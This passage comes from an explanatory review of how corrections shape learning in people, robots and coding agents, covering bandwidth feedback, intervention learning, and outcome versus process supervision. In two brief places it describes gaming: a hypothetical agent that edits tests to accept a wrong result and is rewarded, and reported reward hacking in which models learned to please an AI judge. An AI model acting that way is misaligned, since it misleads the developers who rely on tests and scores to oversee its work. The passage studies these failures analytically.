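Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, used 876 corrections from the same 120 people to estimate how much a person values each state of the robot. They turned each correction into two kinds of comparison. For the time after the takeover, they treated the path the person chose as better than the path the robot had planned. For the time before it, they assumed that people step in because things are getting worse, so each moment should be slightly worse than the one before. In a variant, the robot's behaviour can improve to a peak before declining.

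The researchers tested the estimated values by using them to infer the goal and to forecast how soon a person would step in. Comparisons from after the takeover were especially good for inferring the goal if they matched the two paths point by point instead of as wholes. Comparisons from before the takeover gave the best forecasts, with an average error of about 0.9 seconds, against about 1.2 seconds for the point-by-point comparisons. A model with a separate set of values for each kind of comparison did well at both tasks, including with people whose corrections it had not trained on.

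Comparing each moment only with the next one worked better than comparing all earlier moments with all later ones. A correction may therefore be good evidence that things had recently been getting worse, but weaker evidence about the whole movement. The simple decline also did better than the version with a peak. Both findings are consistent with a supervisor who tolerates a growing error up to a point, although Wang and Fitzgerald did not test Zhu and colleagues' threshold directly. They also didn't train a robot with the values, so we don't yet know whether these comparisons would reduce the number of corrections it needs.

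### Delay for people and for networks

A delay before the correction matters for people because, while they wait, they may judge the attempt, forget how it felt, or lose the prediction that adaptation depends on. An eight-second delay can help or harm, depending on which of these matters for the task.

Nothing like this happens in a stored network. If the system has recorded the camera image and the joint angles, an engineer can label them a month later with the same effect on training as if they had done it the same afternoon. The supervisor of the mug robot can therefore repair a late correction by going back in the recording to the point where the arm first went wrong and marking what it should have done there. This takes time, but it solves both the credit assignment problem and the missing data problem.

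A programmer correcting a coding agent can deal with the first problem more easily, by naming the file and the edit that caused the trouble. But if ten more edits already depend on that one, the agent will have to redo them too.

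## Should small errors be left uncorrected?

Zhu and colleagues' supervisors let some errors grow because they noticed them late or hoped that the car would recover. A teacher can also let small errors pass on purpose. In research on human learning this is called bandwidth feedback: the learner gets feedback only when an error exceeds a set tolerance. For a result x, a target G and a tolerance τ, the rule is to give feedback if

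$$|x-G| > \tau G$$

If someone is learning to make a movement last 1,000 milliseconds and the tolerance is 10%, they get no feedback on attempts that last from 900 to 1,100 milliseconds.

| Trial | Time (ms) | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,310 | "310 too slow" |
| 2 | 840 | "160 too fast" |
| 3 | 1,170 | "170 too slow" |
| 4 | 930 | none |
| 5 | 1,120 | "120 too slow" |
| 6 | 1,060 | none |
| 7 | 880 | "120 too fast" |
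| 8 | 1,040 | none |
| 9 | 970 | none |
| 10 | 1,020 | none |

The learner gets feedback on four of the first five trials and one of the last five, although nobody scheduled the reduction. If the times are normally distributed around the target, the learner gets feedback on 62% of trials when the standard deviation is 200 milliseconds, 32% when it is 100, and 5% when it is 50. This resembles a faded schedule, except that feedback decreases as the learner improves and increases again if performance slips.

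When only large errors are corrected, learners get fewer corrections, and each one is more likely to address a real fault. Learners who know the rule can also infer from silence that the attempt was good enough and that they have no reason to change anything. Lucas, Carvalho and Ugrinowitsch (2019), in *Effects of bandwidth knowledge of results by components*, argue that bandwidth feedback therefore doesn't really reduce feedback, since learners find out something after every trial.

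The tolerance has to be wide compared with the random variation in the learner's responses. In the example, a learner whose times are correct on average but have a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds would still get feedback on 32% of trials, all of it about random error. A tolerance of twice the standard deviation would prevent most of these corrections.

### Separating the three effects

*Cognitive Learning Strategies to Mimic Knowledge of Results Manipulations* (Kirazci, 1998) describes the usual starting point, Sherwood's 1988 experiment, in which people practised bending the elbow in a target time of 200 milliseconds. One group got feedback after every trial, a second only after errors of more than 5%, and a third only after errors of more than 10%. The 5% group got feedback on 54.5% of practice trials and the 10% group on 31.4%. The groups were about equally accurate, but at retention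 the 10% group was more consistent than the group that got feedback after every trial. Any of the three effects could explain this difference in consistency.

*Bandwidth Knowledge of Results and Motor Learning* (Lee and Carnahan, 1990) controlled for feedback frequency by pairing each person in a bandwidth group with a yoked person, who got feedback on the same trials regardless of their own performance. Participants practised an arm movement 60 times, with a target time of 500 milliseconds. The bandwidth groups improved more during practice than the yoked groups and were more consistent at retention, so lower frequency can't be the whole explanation.

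But yoking leaves the other two effects mixed together. A yoked learner may hear about a small error but not a large one, and also has no reason to take silence as approval. *Observational Learning* comes closer to isolating the effect of knowing what silence means. Two groups, totalling 28 people, watched someone else practise a timing task. Both groups heard the results of the same trials, but the researchers told only the bandwidth group that these were only the incorrect ones. According to Lucas and colleagues, bandwidth groups did better than yoked groups in this line of work, as they did in an experiment by Cauraugh, Chen and Radlo (1993). This suggests that knowing what silence means helps people.

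*Effects of Bandwidth Goals and Bandwidth Knowledge of Results on Motor Learning* (Lee and Maraj, 1994) tested whether bandwidth feedback helps simply by setting people an easier goal. The study gave people either an exact target time or an acceptable range, and combined each goal with either exact or bandwidth feedback. Bandwidth feedback improved learning with both kinds of goal. Lee and Maraj conclude that being told about an error can itself stop people from working it out for themselves, which fits the guidance hypothesis.

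The doubts about small samples apply at least as much here as to research on feedback frequency. As Kirazci points out, Lee and Carnahan found a significant benefit for consistency but not for accuracy, while Lee and Maraj found the opposite. If researchers can count a significant result on either measure as a success, chance alone will produce successes more often than the usual 5%. The retention tests in these two experiments also came only 5 and 10 minutes after practice, so they are weak evidence about lasting learning.

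Kirazci's own experiment found no benefit from leaving small errors uncorrected. Eighteen people had to knock down two small barriers in 1,000 milliseconds. Six always saw their time, six saw it only if they were more than 5% off, and six always saw it but were told to ignore it when they were within 5%. The groups didn't differ significantly five minutes after practice. Kirazci blamed the method, including the participants' varied ages and motivation, rather than the bandwidth effect itself. With six people per group, two groups would have to differ by about 1.3 standard deviations for the result to be significant, so the experiment is little evidence against the effect.

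The best width for the error band is also unsettled. *Thin bandwidth knowledge of results (KR) improves performance consistency* reports an advantage for a narrow band in a keypad task, but in an experiment with judo athletes learning a throw, a wide band worked better.

### The gymnastics experiment

The most impressive result comes from a real sport. In *Benefits of Bandwidth Feedback in Learning a Complex Gymnastic Skill* (Sadowski, Mastalerz and Niznikowski, 2013), 30 boys aged about 11 learned a round-off followed by a tucked backward somersault, practising it ten times per session, four sessions a week, for 16 weeks. After each attempt, a coach told 15 of the boys about every error and how to fix it. The other 15 heard only about errors in key body positions: at take-off, at the start and end of the tuck, and at landing. The researchers chose these by asking 26 experienced coaches which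 positions mattered most.

The boys who got feedback only on key elements received an average of 5.5 pieces per session, compared with 7.9 for the others. Judges scored them 6% higher than the others a day after training ended, and 7% higher a week later. Sadowski and colleagues report these differences as 3.18 and 3.65 standard deviations, which would mean almost every boy in the key-elements group did better than almost every boy in the other group.

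Effects that large are rare in research on learning, and the average effect of reduced feedback frequency is around 0.2 at most. The effect was so large partly because scores within each group were very close together. A difference of 6% is 0.6 points on the judges' ten-point scale, so the standard deviation must have been only about 0.2 points. The paper doesn't mention whether the judges knew which boys were in which group. Video measurements of joint angles showed smaller effects. The significant differences at retention were between 0.78 and 0.99 standard deviations, just above the smallest difference that would be significant with groups of 15. The researchers also compared many joints and positions, so a few of these differences may be due to chance.

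The experiment also can't show that silence helped, because both groups were told to treat an attempt without comment as correct. It had no yoked group either. The groups differed in which errors the coach mentioned. The tolerance depended on an error's importance, not its size, so a large fault in an unimportant position went uncorrected.

Lucas and colleagues tried to test the same idea in the laboratory. People pressed four keys in 900 milliseconds, with a set share of that time for each of the three intervals between presses. One group always saw its error for every interval, while the other saw a zero for any interval within 15% of its target. A day later, the groups didn't differ significantly on any measure. Lucas and colleagues suspect that people find it confusing to be told one interval was right and another wrong, because the total time is fixed and lengthening one interval means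 shortening another. But their tolerance was also the same percentage for every interval, so the study left out the coaches' judgment of what mattered, which was the distinctive feature of the gymnastics experiment.

There is little evidence that leaving small errors uncorrected harms human learners, and it may make their performance more consistent. The size of the benefit is uncertain, and the only very large effect comes from one experiment that is not enough to rely on alone.

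### Silence as approval in robots

Robots can also learn from the times when a human doesn't correct them, if their designers decide how to interpret those times. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues proposed one method for this, EIL, in *Learning from Interventions* (2020) and described it more fully in *Expert Intervention Learning* (2021). It is one of the methods that Zhu and colleagues compared with their own. EIL assumes that the human has a region of acceptable behaviour in mind. The human does nothing while the robot stays in that region, even if they would have acted differently, and takes over to bring it back as soon as it leaves.

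Silence is worth using, as an example shows. Suppose the mug robot can carry a mug over a clear part of the table or past a stack of plates, and whenever it goes past the plates, the supervisor takes over and steers it away from them. A policy that learns only from the takeovers could copy the steering perfectly and still go past the plates every time. Nothing in its training data favours the clear route, because the supervisor never had to demonstrate it. Spencer and colleagues give an abstract version of this example as an objection to HG-DAgger, which learns only from takeovers.

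EIL trains a network to give each action a in state s a cost Q(s,a), and the robot picks the action with the lowest cost. A fixed number B marks the border of acceptable behaviour. Each takeover yields three kinds of training data:

- The robot's actions well before the takeover count as good enough and should cost no more than B.
- Its actions just before the takeover count as bad and should cost more than B.
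- The human's actions during the takeover should cost less than any alternative in the same state.

Training penalises the network for breaking these constraints, in proportion to how far it breaks them:

$$\ell_{\text{good}}=\max(0,\;Q(s,a)-B)$$

$$\ell_{\text{bad}}=\max(0,\;B-Q(s,a))$$

$$\ell_{\text{human}}=\sum_{a'}\max(0,\;Q(s,a)-Q(s,a'))$$

The total loss is the sum of the first two plus λ times the last, where λ sets how much copying the human matters. (Strictly, a network that gave every action a cost of exactly B would also have a loss of zero. A margin between good and bad would rule this out.)

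Suppose B = 0 and the network gives an uncorrected action a cost of 0.4. The penalty is 0.4, and training lowers the cost until it reaches 0. Below that, the penalty is zero whether the cost is −0.1 or −2, so it does not train the network to favor one acceptable action over another. Similarly, a person given bandwidth feedback has no reason to change an attempt that received no comment.

Spencer and colleagues tested EIL on a one-tenth-scale car that had to make a sharp right turn. They counted the last 15 steps before each takeover as bad because the car's controller planned 15 steps ahead. The table shows how many steps of data each method needed before the car stopped hitting things, and how jerkily the final policy steered.

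| Method | Steps of human control | Total steps | Jerkiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 |
| Behaviour cloning | over 1,680, still colliding | over 1,680 | 0.0090 |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 |

In simulation, EIL learned faster than the other methods. On the real car, it needed more data than HG-DAgger to avoid collisions, but it drove more smoothly. HG-DAgger's data consisted mostly of abrupt recoveries, so its car swerved even when it had nothing to recover from. EIL also learned from the long stretches when the car drove smoothly and the human did not intervene.

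In the simulation, the researchers also varied how much error the expert tolerated. An intermediate tolerance led to the lowest error after 200 steps and required less work from the expert than a strict one. A very strict expert kept the car from making mistakes it could have learned from, and a very lenient one hardly ever showed it what to do. This is some evidence for leaving small errors uncorrected, but the expert was a program that applied its threshold with perfect consistency.

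### When silence is misleading

In the laboratory experiments with people, silence reliably meant that the error was small, because a computer measured every attempt and the bandwidth groups knew the rule. A robot's supervisor is a person who may be slow, distracted, too trusting or unable to see the error, so their silence is less reliable.

A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that 10% of a robot's actions are bad, and that the supervisor never interrupts a good one. If d is the share of bad actions that the supervisor catches, the chance that an uncorrected action is bad is

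$$P(\text{bad}\mid\text{silence})=\frac{0.1(1-d)}{0.1(1-d)+0.9}$$

If 10% of a learner's actions are wrong and the supervisor lets one pass without intervening, the chance that it is wrong drops to about 1% for a supervisor who catches 90% of errors and about 5% for one who catches half. It stays at 10% if the supervisor can't see the error. Expert Intervention Learning (EIL) treats the action as good enough in all three cases.

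Slow reactions are the easiest problem to fix. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) explains that EIL labels states as bad from shortly before the takeover until shortly before the human hands back control, since the first moments of a rescue aren't desirable either. This works if the delay is short and fairly constant. With longer delays, EIL's short window leaves much of the drift labelled as good, which may be why the method did so badly on Zhu and colleagues' highway task.

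Distraction makes a supervisor's feedback inconsistent from one run to the next. A supervisor who misses a bad grip today may catch it tomorrow, and with enough data the conflicting labels at least show that something is wrong. The supervisor's trust in the robot is harder to deal with because it tends to grow as the robot improves. As it grows, the supervisor gives fewer corrections, and the absence of a correction becomes less informative.

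Errors that the supervisor can't see are the worst case. If the mug robot grips too hard but the mug doesn't crack until later, the supervisor will stay silent every time, and more data will only reinforce the grip. Similarly, a programmer who watches a coding agent's tests pass may never notice that it has stored a password in plain text.

Even an attentive person doesn't judge each action separately. *Q-OIL* (2026) analysed real takeovers and compared the value of the robot's action with that of the best action available. The ratio was almost the same whether or not people took over. Instead, people tended to take over after the robot's progress had stalled or reversed. Silence after a single action is therefore weak evidence about that action, although a long silence during steady progress is probably better evidence about the whole stretch.

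Inconsistent supervision also limits what a robot can learn. Spencer and colleagues tested EIL and HG-DAgger in a racing game with an expert program that often gave very different scores to similar-looking situations. Both methods learned quickly at first and then stopped improving. Spencer and colleagues expect a novice human to have a similar effect. One response is to model the person instead of assuming a fixed rule, as *MILE* (2025) does by estimating how interventions come about, including why people sometimes choose not to step in.

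### Which errors should a tolerance cover?

A supervisor who allows any error below a fixed size ignores the error's consequences. In Spencer and colleagues' right-turn example, this supervisor would allow a path that clips the tip of the corner and crashes the car, because it differs only modestly from a safe path in the features that the controller measures.

Correcting a student whenever it acts differently from the teacher also produces needless corrections. *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (2023) compared two kinds of artificial teacher for a simulated car. The first took over whenever the student's action differed from its own, and the second only when its own action had a higher expected value. In one scene where the car was behind a slower vehicle, the first teacher took over and kept following, while the second let the student overtake. The second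 teacher also soon stopped intervening in most situations, while the first continued to intervene often.

*RLIF* (2023) uses a similar rule to simulate human experts. The simulated expert steps in with about 95% probability when the expected value of the robot's action is more than a margin δ below that of the expert's own action. A smaller δ represents an expert who corrects smaller errors.

A further step would be to set the tolerance on expected harm alone. (None of these papers proposes this rule. It is an inference from their results.) Let H(s,a) be the harm to expect if the robot takes action a in state s and a competent controller takes over afterwards, and let a* be the safest action available. The supervisor would correct the robot if

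$$H(s,a)-H(s,a^*) > h$$

where h is the most extra harm that the supervisor will accept from one action. Unlike a rule based on value, this would ignore an action that was merely slow or clumsy. The table compares it with a tolerance of 2 centimetres, using invented numbers and an h of 2 percentage points in the chance of breaking the mug.

| Moment | Deviation | Added chance of a broken mug | Tolerance of 2 cm | Tolerance of 2 points |
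|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging across an empty table | 10 cm | 0.1 points | Correct | Leave |
| Reaching for the handle | 1.5 cm | 1 point | Leave | Leave |
| Setting the mug down at the edge of the shelf | 0.5 cm | 10 points | Leave | Correct |

If harm grows in proportion to the deviation, a tolerance of 2 points allows an error of two metres over the table but only one millimetre at the edge of the shelf, so no single tolerance in centimetres would suit both.

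Small harms can add up, though. If each of 50 actions adds just under 2 points to the chance of breakage, the supervisor never steps in, yet the mug breaks about 64% of the time. The rule also needs a limit on total harm over time, like the one in Zhu and colleagues' model of when experts take over.

The supervisor also has to estimate the harm before it happens. People may not do this naturally, since those in *Q-OIL* tended to wait until progress had visibly stalled, which is too late if half a centimetre decides whether the mug falls. It is simpler to decide in advance which parts of the task need a strict tolerance, as the gymnastics coaches did when they picked four positions out of a whole somersault. The supervisor of the mug robot could correct every visible error near the edge of the shelf and leave errors in the swing across the table uncorrected.

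## How much detail should one correction carry?

Once the supervisor of the mug robot has decided to correct an error, they must choose how much behaviour the correction should cover and how much detail it should give. "That one failed" covers the whole attempt but gives little detail. "Turn the wrist ten degrees just before you close" gives much more detail, but only about half a second of the attempt. The two choices can also vary separately. For example, a coach can sum up a whole training session in one mark out of ten or in two pages of notes.

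### Feedback on a whole set of attempts

Summary feedback covers several attempts at once. In the main experiment by Schmidt and Shapiro, 72 students moved a slide along a track and tried to make the movement last exactly 1,000 milliseconds. After each of 140 attempts, the experimenter marked the time on a graph. Depending on their group, students saw the graph for ten seconds after every attempt or after every 5, 10 or 15 attempts.

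During practice, longer summaries meant a larger bias, which is how far a student's average time was from the target in either direction. The group averages were 22, 32, 48 and 52 milliseconds. Ten minutes later, in a test without feedback, the groups didn't differ significantly. After two days the order had reversed. Students who had seen every result straight away were off by about 51 milliseconds, and those who had waited for 15 results were off by about 26. (The sentence that gives these two figures attaches them to the opposite groups, but this contradicts the rest of Schmidt and Shapiro's account.)

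Schmidt and colleagues apparently describe the same experiment in their 1989 paper. They were looking for an inverted U, with the best retention at some intermediate summary length. The guidance hypothesis predicts this because short summaries should make learners dependent on feedback and very long ones should give them too little guidance. Instead, retention improved steadily up to the longest summary they tried, but they still favoured the guidance hypothesis.

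A toy model shows how a peak could exist and still not appear. Suppose a learner's aim starts out wrong by b, each attempt has random scatter with standard deviation σ, and after every summary of n attempts the learner corrects half of the average miss. After m summaries, the expected squared error in the learner's aim is

$$\frac{b^2}{4^m} + \frac{\sigma^2}{3n}\left(1-\frac{1}{4^m}\right)$$

The first term is what remains of the original error, and it shrinks with the number of summaries. The second comes from reacting to random scatter, and it shrinks with their length. With 140 attempts, b = 200 milliseconds and σ = 50 milliseconds, the typical error left after practice is:

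| Attempts per summary | Remaining error in aim (ms) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29 |
| 5 | 13 |
| 10 | 9 |
| 20 | 7 |
| 35 | 13 |
| 70 | 50 |

With these numbers the best summary length is around 20 attempts, and an experiment that tested lengths only up to 15 would have found that longer was always better. The best length also depends on how much practice there is and how far off the learner starts, so a beginner with time for 30 attempts shouldn't have to wait for 15 of them before getting any feedback. But the model can't fully explain the results, because it predicts a difference straight after practice, and there was none after ten minutes. Schmidt and Shapiro suggest that the long summaries may have protected people against forgetting.

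The result is also less solid than its fame suggests. With 18 students per group, the difference after two days was only just significant, and it appeared only in bias, while consistency was about equal. In discussing another of their experiments, Schmidt and Shapiro treat consistency as more important, because people can usually remove a bias within a trial or two once they get feedback again. Patterson (1996), in *The effects of presentation frequency of summary and average KR*, found no significant effect on bias or consistency in two retention tests. Read cautiously, the evidence seems to show that saving up feedback for a while does little lasting harm, much as Marschall and colleagues concluded about leaving some of it out.

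An average of the same 15 attempts would lose details that the graph shows, such as whether the misses were all on one side or scattered around the target.

### Direction, rough size and exact size

The precision of feedback is how much information it gives about a single attempt. In 1932, Trowbridge and Cason had people draw lines of a set length and, after each attempt, told them either nothing, a nonsense syllable, "right" or "wrong", or the exact error. The people who heard the exact error did best. However, this experiment and most later ones measured performance only during practice.

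*Knowledge of Results Precision and Learning* (Mendes and Godinho, 1994) reviewed 31 studies of feedback precision. Among adults, more precise feedback improved performance during practice in 16 of 26 studies. It improved retention in 5 of 12, and transfer to a changed task in none of 3. Children benefited in only 2 of 7 studies even during practice, perhaps because they need more time to make sense of a number. Counting significant results tends to miss small benefits when studies are small, as most of these were. But none of the 12 adult studies with a retention test found that precision did harm, so the review shows no sign of the reversal that the guidance hypothesis would predict.

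Núñez Sánchez and Gálvez González (2010) later ran a larger experiment, reported in *Influence of three accuracy levels of knowledge of results on motor skill*, in which 180 blindfolded students threw a tennis ball at a target three metres away. During 24 practice throws, a third of the students heard only whether they had hit the target. Another third also heard whether a miss was long or short, and the rest heard all of this plus the distance in centimetres. The table shows the share of throws that hit the target in tests without feedback.

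| Feedback in practice | Before practice | Straight after | 15 minutes later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit or miss | 13% | 28% | 21% |
| Long or short | 16% | 30% | 28% |
| Long or short, and by how much | 16% | 31% | 34% |

In the last test, both groups that had heard the direction did significantly better than the group that hadn't, but they did not differ significantly from each other. Núñez Sánchez and Gálvez González conclude that direction alone is more efficient for beginners, but their figures don't support this very well. The students who also heard the distance hit the target most often in both later tests, though their lead of six percentage points in the last one is about what chance could produce with six throws per person. Fifteen minutes is also a short time to test for lasting learning.

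Exact distances probably add little to rough ones, however much they improve on direction alone. In the most precise group, the middle half of a typical student's throws covered 37 centimetres by the end of the experiment, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 27 centimetres. One throw therefore gives only a vague idea of where the student is aiming. Rounding each distance to a multiple of q adds a variance of about q²/12. Rounding to the nearest 20 centimetres would raise the standard deviation from 27 to about 27.6 centimetres, so "about 40 too far" is nearly as useful as "43 too far".

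The learner also has to understand the number. In 1974, Rogers reported an ideal level of precision, beyond which people learned less. Later experiments suggested that this difference disappears if people know what the units mean. Some people may also turn the number into a category such as "much too far" before they use it, which takes time and loses the extra precision. Familiar units matter less when the result is a speed that nobody can easily picture. In Smoll's *Effects of precision of information feedback upon acquisition of a motor skill* (1972), for example, 45 people tried to bowl at 70% of their maximum speed. Mendes and Godinho count this experiment among those in which precision helped during practice.

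### Describing a fault and saying how to fix it

More detailed feedback does not always lead to better learning. Knowledge of performance (KP) usually contains more detail than knowledge of results (KR), and the review *When is knowledge of performance (KP) superior to knowledge of results (KR)* compared them across 19 studies. Prescriptive KP, which tells the learner what to change, led to better learning than KR alone, and so did combining it with KR. Descriptive KP, which only reports what the movement was like, led to worse learning than KR.

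The studies were of mixed quality and included only novices, so the finding may not apply to experts. It makes sense for beginners, though, because a novice who hears "your elbow was bent at 40 degrees" doesn't know whether that is a fault or which way to change it. "12 cm too far" at least implies what to do next. According to the review, feedback helps when it eases the search for a movement that achieves the goal, and a detailed description can fail to do that.

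### Five corrections for one coding error

The same choice comes up for language-model agents, but their mistakes are often buried in a long series of steps. Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a web shop whose order page shows delivery times an hour late. The agent finds the cause in 11 steps. At step 12 it changes a date function shared by the whole site, when it should have changed only the order page. The invoices now show the wrong times, and the agent tries to repair them through step 40, but the tests still fail.

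| Correction | What the agent's training receives | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One score for the run | "Failed" | Which step was wrong, and what to do instead |
| A label for each step | Step 12 is bad | What was wrong with it, and what to do instead |
| A label for each token (a word or part of a word) | The file name in step 12 is bad | Which file to change |
| A replacement action | The right edit for step 12 | Why it is better, and where else this applies |
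| A written comment | "Other pages use the shared function, so convert the time on the order page" | How to turn the advice into different choices at step 12 |

The replacement action includes details that don't matter. An agent trained to copy the programmer's edit also learns its variable names and line breaks, which could just as well have been different. A comment leaves those details out and gives a reason for the correction, which could help with a similar fault in another project if the training process can use that reason.

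### Outcome supervision and process supervision

Outcome supervision gives one signal for the end result of a run, and process supervision gives one for each step. With a score for the whole run, reinforcement learning treats all 40 steps alike. Many algorithms subtract the average score first, which makes every action in a better-than-average run more likely and every action in a worse one less likely. The 11 sensible steps that found the cause therefore become less likely, along with the bad edit.

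Over many runs this averages out, because the sensible steps turn up in successful runs too. A rough calculation gives an idea of how long it takes. Suppose half of all runs make the right edit at step 12 and score 1, the other half make the wrong one and score 0, and each of the other 39 steps is a choice between two equally good options. After subtracting the average of 0.5, each run pushes every choice up or down by 0.5. After n runs, the total push towards the right edit is 0.5n. The other 39 choices are pushed about at random, and the combined size of those pushes is typically

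$$0.5\sqrt{39n}$$

The useful push becomes larger than the random ones only after 39 runs. If a label singles out step 12, there are no random pushes and the first run helps. The gap grows with the length of the task, and real tasks are more complicated than this one because they have several errors that interact.

Outcome supervision can also reward bad behaviour. If the agent had edited the tests to accept the wrong time, the run would have scored 1, and training would have made every step in it more likely. A person labelling each step would have had a chance to notice the edit.

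It isn't obvious how to label the steps after the error. Steps 13 to 40 may be competent attempts to repair the invoices. Judged on their own they are good, but they are also part of a plan that the agent should never have followed. One consistent answer is to label each step by how much it changes the chance of success. If V is that chance, the label for step t is

$$V(s_t) - V(s_{t-1})$$

Suppose the chance of success is 0.6 at the start, 0.7 once the agent has found the cause, 0.1 after step 12, and 0 at the end. If each step's label is the change in that chance, the first 11 steps get +0.1 between them, step 12 gets −0.6, and the remaining 28 share −0.1, so the labels hardly penalize the agent for its repairs. The labels add up to −0.6, which is the final result minus the chance at the start. Labels of this kind only distribute the outcome score over the steps responsible for it.

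### What finer labels cost

The most obvious drawback of labelling every step is the time it takes. A programmer can see in a minute whether the tests pass, but labelling all 40 steps at half a minute each takes 20 minutes. At that rate, labelling 100 runs takes over 33 hours.

A computer can instead estimate the chance of success by restarting the agent many times from the same point and counting how often it succeeds. Ten restarts before step 12 and ten after it would usually be enough to detect a large error, such as one that lowers the chance of success from 0.7 to 0.1. Detecting a drop from 0.70 to 0.65 with reasonable confidence takes about 700 restarts on each side, so subtle errors still require a lot of computation to find, even without a human.

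Finer labels also produce more false alarms, because good steps greatly outnumber bad ones. Suppose a run has 40 steps, one of them bad, and the programmer catches a bad step 90% of the time but also marks 5% of good steps as bad. Each run then gets an average of 0.9 correct marks and 1.95 wrong ones, so 68% of the steps marked as bad are good. Labelling tokens makes this worse. If the run contains 2,000 tokens and five are bad, a labeller who finds all five but wrongly marks 1% of the rest will mark about 20 good tokens, or four for every bad one.

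Some good steps can look like mistakes. An agent might put a bug back on purpose to check that a new test catches it, or search an unlikely folder to rule it out. Anyone who judges that step alone will probably mark it as a mistake, and training will then discourage a useful habit. A score for the whole run avoids this error because it depends only on the result. Whole-run scores are therefore safer when the result is easy to check and the labeller doesn't know the task well. Labelling each step is more useful when tasks are long, runs are expensive, and the labeller can tell a real error from an odd-looking choice.

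Labelling only some steps would reduce both costs. The programmer in the example could skip the 28 repairs and mark step 12 alone.

### Turning a comment into a training signal

A written comment can't go straight into a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, which needs a number. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Coach*, propose a way to use the words themselves. Their method trains a model on open-ended requests, such as writing a chapter of a travel guide, where no test can decide whether the answer is right. It has four steps:

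1. The model being trained writes an answer.
2. A second model, the coach, compares the answer with a list of quality criteria and writes general advice for similar tasks.
3. A teacher reads the request with this advice. The teacher is normally a frozen copy of the original model, so it knows nothing extra apart from the advice.
4. At each token of the answer, training moves the model's probabilities towards the teacher's.

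The model itself never sees the advice. If x is the request, y the answer, e the advice and y_{<t} the part of the answer before token t, the loss is

$$\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid e,x,y_{<t})\big)$$

D_KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and it is zero when they are the same. Suppose the answer has reached "Morocco's markets are", and the model gives "amazing" a probability of 0.8 and "labyrinthine" 0.2. The coach has advised against repeating general superlatives, so the teacher gives them 0.3 and 0.7. The loss at this token is then 0.8 ln(0.8/0.3) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.7), or about 0.53. Where the advice makes no difference, for instance at the word "the", the two sets of probabilities are nearly equal and the loss is close to zero. One comment on the whole answer therefore provides a separate signal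 for every token without anyone having to label the tokens.

This also avoids making the agent dependent on reminders, which could happen if developers trained it on transcripts full of them. Here the reminder shapes the training target but isn't in the input, so the model has to learn to behave well without it.

Ye and colleagues compared this with reinforcement learning in which the same second model gave each answer a score from 1 to 10. They trained two small models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on 7,500 real user requests. Either a copy of the original model or OpenAI's GPT-4o provided the feedback, and GPT-4o judged the results. Across the four combinations of trained model and feedback provider, each tested on five sets of tasks, written advice did better in 18 of 20 comparisons. The two largest gains were 5.4 and 5.9 points. The methods tied in one comparison, and scoring did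 better in the other, by 38.2% to 37.4%.

On a sample of the training requests, however, the models trained on scores improved more. They had apparently learned to please the judge in ways that worked only on those requests, a problem known as reward hacking. Advice seems to reduce reward hacking, but it can't help if the coach's judgment is biased.

### Capacity and usefulness

Ye and colleagues explain the advantage partly by how much information each format can carry. A score from 1 to 10 has ten possible values, so it carries at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. A comment of 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 150,000 can carry at most

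$$1024 \times \log_2 150{,}000 \approx 17{,}600 \text{ bits}$$

This is over 5,000 times as much, but it is an upper limit on the channel's capacity. Ye and colleagues point out that the usable information can be far smaller, because ordinary language is repetitive and the coach may miss the point. A string of 1,024 random tokens would reach the full 17,600 bits and contain nothing the agent could learn from. In the coding example, it takes only 5.3 bits to identify which of 40 steps went wrong and 7.6 more to pick the right file out of 200, and these 13 bits are most of what the agent needs.

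Ye and colleagues' experiment with a smaller model, of 1.7 billion parameters, shows that capacity and results are only loosely connected. They varied what the teacher read and measured the quality of answers to new requests and the accuracy on a separate instruction-following test.

| Feedback | Quality of answers | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 64.8 | 68.0% |
| Score from 1 to 10 (reinforcement learning) | 67.7 | 67.6% |
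| One of ten fixed pieces of advice | 66.3 | 68.5% |
| The coach's full critique | 67.9 | 64.6% |
| The list of criteria, with no comment on the answer | 68.1 | 65.6% |
| General advice drawn from the critique | 68.6 | 68.8% |

The full critique contained everything the general advice was based on, yet it barely beat the score and made the model worse at following instructions. Ye and colleagues think a teacher given a critique starts to write like a critic. When they added the model's own answer to the critique, training broke down within a few steps. The fixed advice had the same capacity as the score but led to lower quality, though the two also used different training methods.

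The list of criteria did better than the score and the full critique, and came within half a point of the tailored advice, even though it includes no feedback on what the model wrote. Much of the benefit of a detailed correction may therefore come from explaining what a good answer looks like, which a teacher can do once for each task. These differences in quality are small, and each task called for a single answer, so the same may not hold for an agent that takes 40 steps.

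General advice worked better than a full critique, just as prescriptive KP works better than descriptive KP for people, though probably for different reasons. A beginner can't work out what to do from a description. The teacher model could work out what to do from the critique, but the critique also changed the model's style.

On some tasks, a coarse signal loses nothing. Ye and colleagues simulated a learner that had to match a target set of probabilities over 200 tokens. When every token was either right or wrong, a two-level score worked as well as showing the learner the target directly. When some tokens were slightly better than others, a five-level score left the learner unable to distinguish between tokens that shared the top score.

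### More than one kind of correction

Human teachers sometimes use a single score both to evaluate an agent and to encourage it. People who rate a robot tend to score it too generously when they want to encourage it in some direction, which misleads an algorithm that treats the scores only as evaluations. Giving teachers a separate way to signal "more like this" can prevent the problem.

In *The power of combined modalities in interactive robot learning*, Beierling, Beierling and Vollmer (2025) gave people without special training several such options for teaching a robot arm. The basic option was to say which of two movements was better. Earlier work had found this easier than scoring, because people don't have to remember what their earlier scores meant. People could also mark a movement as a guide or as one to avoid, demonstrate it by hand, change its speed, make the robot explore more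 or less, or return to the best movement so far. When someone marked a movement as a guide, the algorithm halved the weight of older ratings instead of reducing it by the usual 10%.

Beierling and colleagues report that the combination improved learning, and that some of the options affected success directly. Only the speed control corrects a single aspect of a movement. With a speed control, the supervisor of the mug robot could slow down an otherwise fine reach without demonstrating it again.

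## Why does imitation learning miss rare but critical actions?

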